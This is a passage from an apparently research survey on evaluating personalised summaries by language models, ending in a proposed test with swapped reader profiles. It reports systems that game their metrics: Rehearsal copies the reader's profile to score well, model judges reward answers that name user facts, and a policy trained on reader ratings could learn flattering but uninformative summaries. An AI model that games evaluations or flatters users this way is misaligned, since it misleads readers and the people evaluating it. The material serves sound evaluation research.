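ComPSum compares a person's texts with other people's texts on the same subjects, then uses a description of what sets that person apart. This made the summaries somewhat easier to match, especially by style. Matching by content, which matters more for Alice and Bob, improved only slightly. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ComPSum scored only 45% for content.

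Rehearsal's results look almost perfect except in the last column. It revises a summary repeatedly using feedback from two language models, neither of which is given the articles. Li and Chaturvedi found that many of its summaries resembled the person's earlier writing instead of the news. This is a real case of a system that is very responsive but badly wrong. Unlike EGISES, AuthorMap would detect if Alice and Bob got each other's summaries, but a system can score well on it by copying the profile.

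In a check on 30 pairs of summaries, AuthorMap agreed with human judges 73 to 80% of the time. However, the judges were not the people the summaries were for. The profiles also contained what people had written, which may differ from what they want to read. For example, a journalist who writes about battles may want to read about other subjects.

EGISES, PerSEval and AuthorMap all score a system over many readers. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) points out that developers also need to know whether one summary is useful to one person, which EGISES and PerSEval were not designed to measure. It proposes scoring a meeting summary on seven criteria, including how well it fits the reader's goals and existing knowledge.

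### What readers understood

The most direct evidence comes from readers. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people without medical training summaries of six reviews of medical research. For three of the reviews, participants read a plain-language summary by experts. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research and then read a summary that a language model had written using those questions.

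Participants averaged 9.83 on comprehension questions after reading the personalised summaries and 9.03 after reading the expert ones, a difference of 0.8 points (plausible range 0.2 to 1.4). Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries, 13 did worse and ten did the same. The participants also rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about, including how well the text was tailored to them.

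This does not show how much of the benefit came from personalisation. The participants had discussed the research with a chatbot before they read the personalised summary, and that discussion could have taught them a lot. The two kinds of summary also differed in author, length and style, and the expert summaries always came first. Only 50 of the 83 people who began the evaluation finished it, and those who disliked the task may have left. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of personalisation. They could have done so by letting everyone talk to the chatbot and then giving half of them a summary based on another person's questions.

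People's ratings had almost no correlation with how much they had understood. A reader can therefore sincerely prefer a summary that leaves them no better informed, and a policy trained on such ratings would learn to write summaries like that.

Chan and colleagues also had five language models write summaries with and without a participant's profile. When GPT-5.2 had a profile written as a list of facts, its summaries met 55% of participants' requests for explanation or background, up from 33% without a profile. But medical literature supported 51% of the explanations it added, down from 64%. PerSEval might not reflect this drop, because a summary can be close to what a reader wanted and still contain a false explanation.

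### What other people preferred

Zhang, Liu and August (2026) compared personalised chatbot answers with generic ones in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They collected facts about 47 real users from the users' past conversations and gave five language models the facts that human annotators considered relevant to a new question. In 54.6% of cases, annotators judged the personalised answer no better than the generic one. The two best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave personalised answers that were only slightly better than generic ones on average.

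All five language models used as judges gave the personalised answers higher marks than people did, and even the best model's marks had a rank correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings. Several openly available models preferred answers that mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while the annotators hardly cared. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges. This preference could explain why the policy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment mentioned the engineer's Tesla, and it is a reason to distrust evaluations in which only language models judge whether a text is personal.

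Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, and the models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings. Disagreement among the annotators limits how high this figure could go, since their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with one another. If the reward models had to predict the average of three such ratings, a standard formula puts the best achievable correlation at about 0.77, which would still leave plenty of room for improvement.

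Agreement may have been low simply because the three hired annotators were judging answers meant for somebody else. They could tell whether an answer was intrusive or irrelevant, but not whether the user would have liked it. The study is good evidence that personalised answers often fail to impress a neutral observer, but it doesn't show how often they please the user. Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally be the judge.

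### A test for a trained policy

These studies suggest a way to test whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning has remembered its readers. The readers rate summaries over several weeks, then the developer trains the policy on these ratings and freezes each reader's profile. As a control, the developer trains a pooled policy on the same ratings with the same method.

The reader-conditioned policy then writes two summaries of each article not used in training, one with Alice's profile and one with Bob's, and the pooled policy writes a third. Alice and Bob each compare all three, in random order and without knowing which is which.

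| Comparison made by the same reader | What a preference for the first summary would show |
|---|---|
| Own profile against the other reader's profile | The policy has learned something that suits this reader in particular |
| Other reader's profile against the pooled policy | The new training has improved summaries for readers in general |
| Own profile against the pooled policy | Either of these, or both |

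Most of the studies described so far made only the last kind of comparison, or a weaker one against a different model.

If the readers also give each summary a mark, one number captures the result. Let $m_A(s_B)$ be Alice's mark for the summary written with Bob's profile, and define the other marks in the same way. The benefit of having the right profile is

$$M=\tfrac12\Big(\big(m_A(s_A)-m_A(s_B)\big)+\big(m_B(s_B)-m_B(s_A)\big)\Big)$$

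If Alice is a generous marker, both of her marks rise and the effect cancels out. If the summary written with Bob's profile is better written, both readers mark it higher, and this also cancels out. Suppose readers give one mark for each fact they wanted. $M$ is then 3 for the personalised system in the earlier table and 0 for both the generic system and the one whose summaries differed but were irrelevant. Unlike PerSEval, $M$ requires no reference summaries and no distance between texts.

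Two studies have already used parts of this design. Roy and colleagues froze the profiles that PREFER had learned for ten users over 100 rounds, then tested them all on the same 50 new products. Evidence selected with a user's profile matched that user's tastes better than evidence selected without one (average similarity 0.74 against 0.51). But the users and their tastes were simulated. Cachola and colleagues recruited human volunteers, who did not know which summaries were personalised and could reject both in a pair. However, the volunteers never saw a summary meant for somebody else.

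The number of comparisons needed to detect personalisation depends heavily on the choice of articles. Suppose that Alice and Bob want different summaries of only one article in five, and that on those articles each prefers the summary written with their own profile 90% of the time. On the rest they have no preference and choose at random. They would then choose their own summary 58% of the time overall, and a researcher would need about 300 comparisons to distinguish this reliably from chance. About a dozen would be enough if the test used only the articles where they differ. The researcher should therefore pick articles on several subjects before seeing any summaries. Judgements by one person tend to resemble each other, so it is better to recruit many readers than to ask a few for hundreds of comparisons.

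The profile should contain only what the policy learned from earlier ratings, not wishes Alice has just stated, as in the test of SumRecom. A gap of a few weeks between her last rating and the test would make the result more convincing.

In some comparisons, evaluators should remove any sentence that mentions the reader, so that a policy gets no credit for merely naming Alice's interests. They should also check the summaries against the articles, to catch a policy that copies the profile as Rehearsal did.
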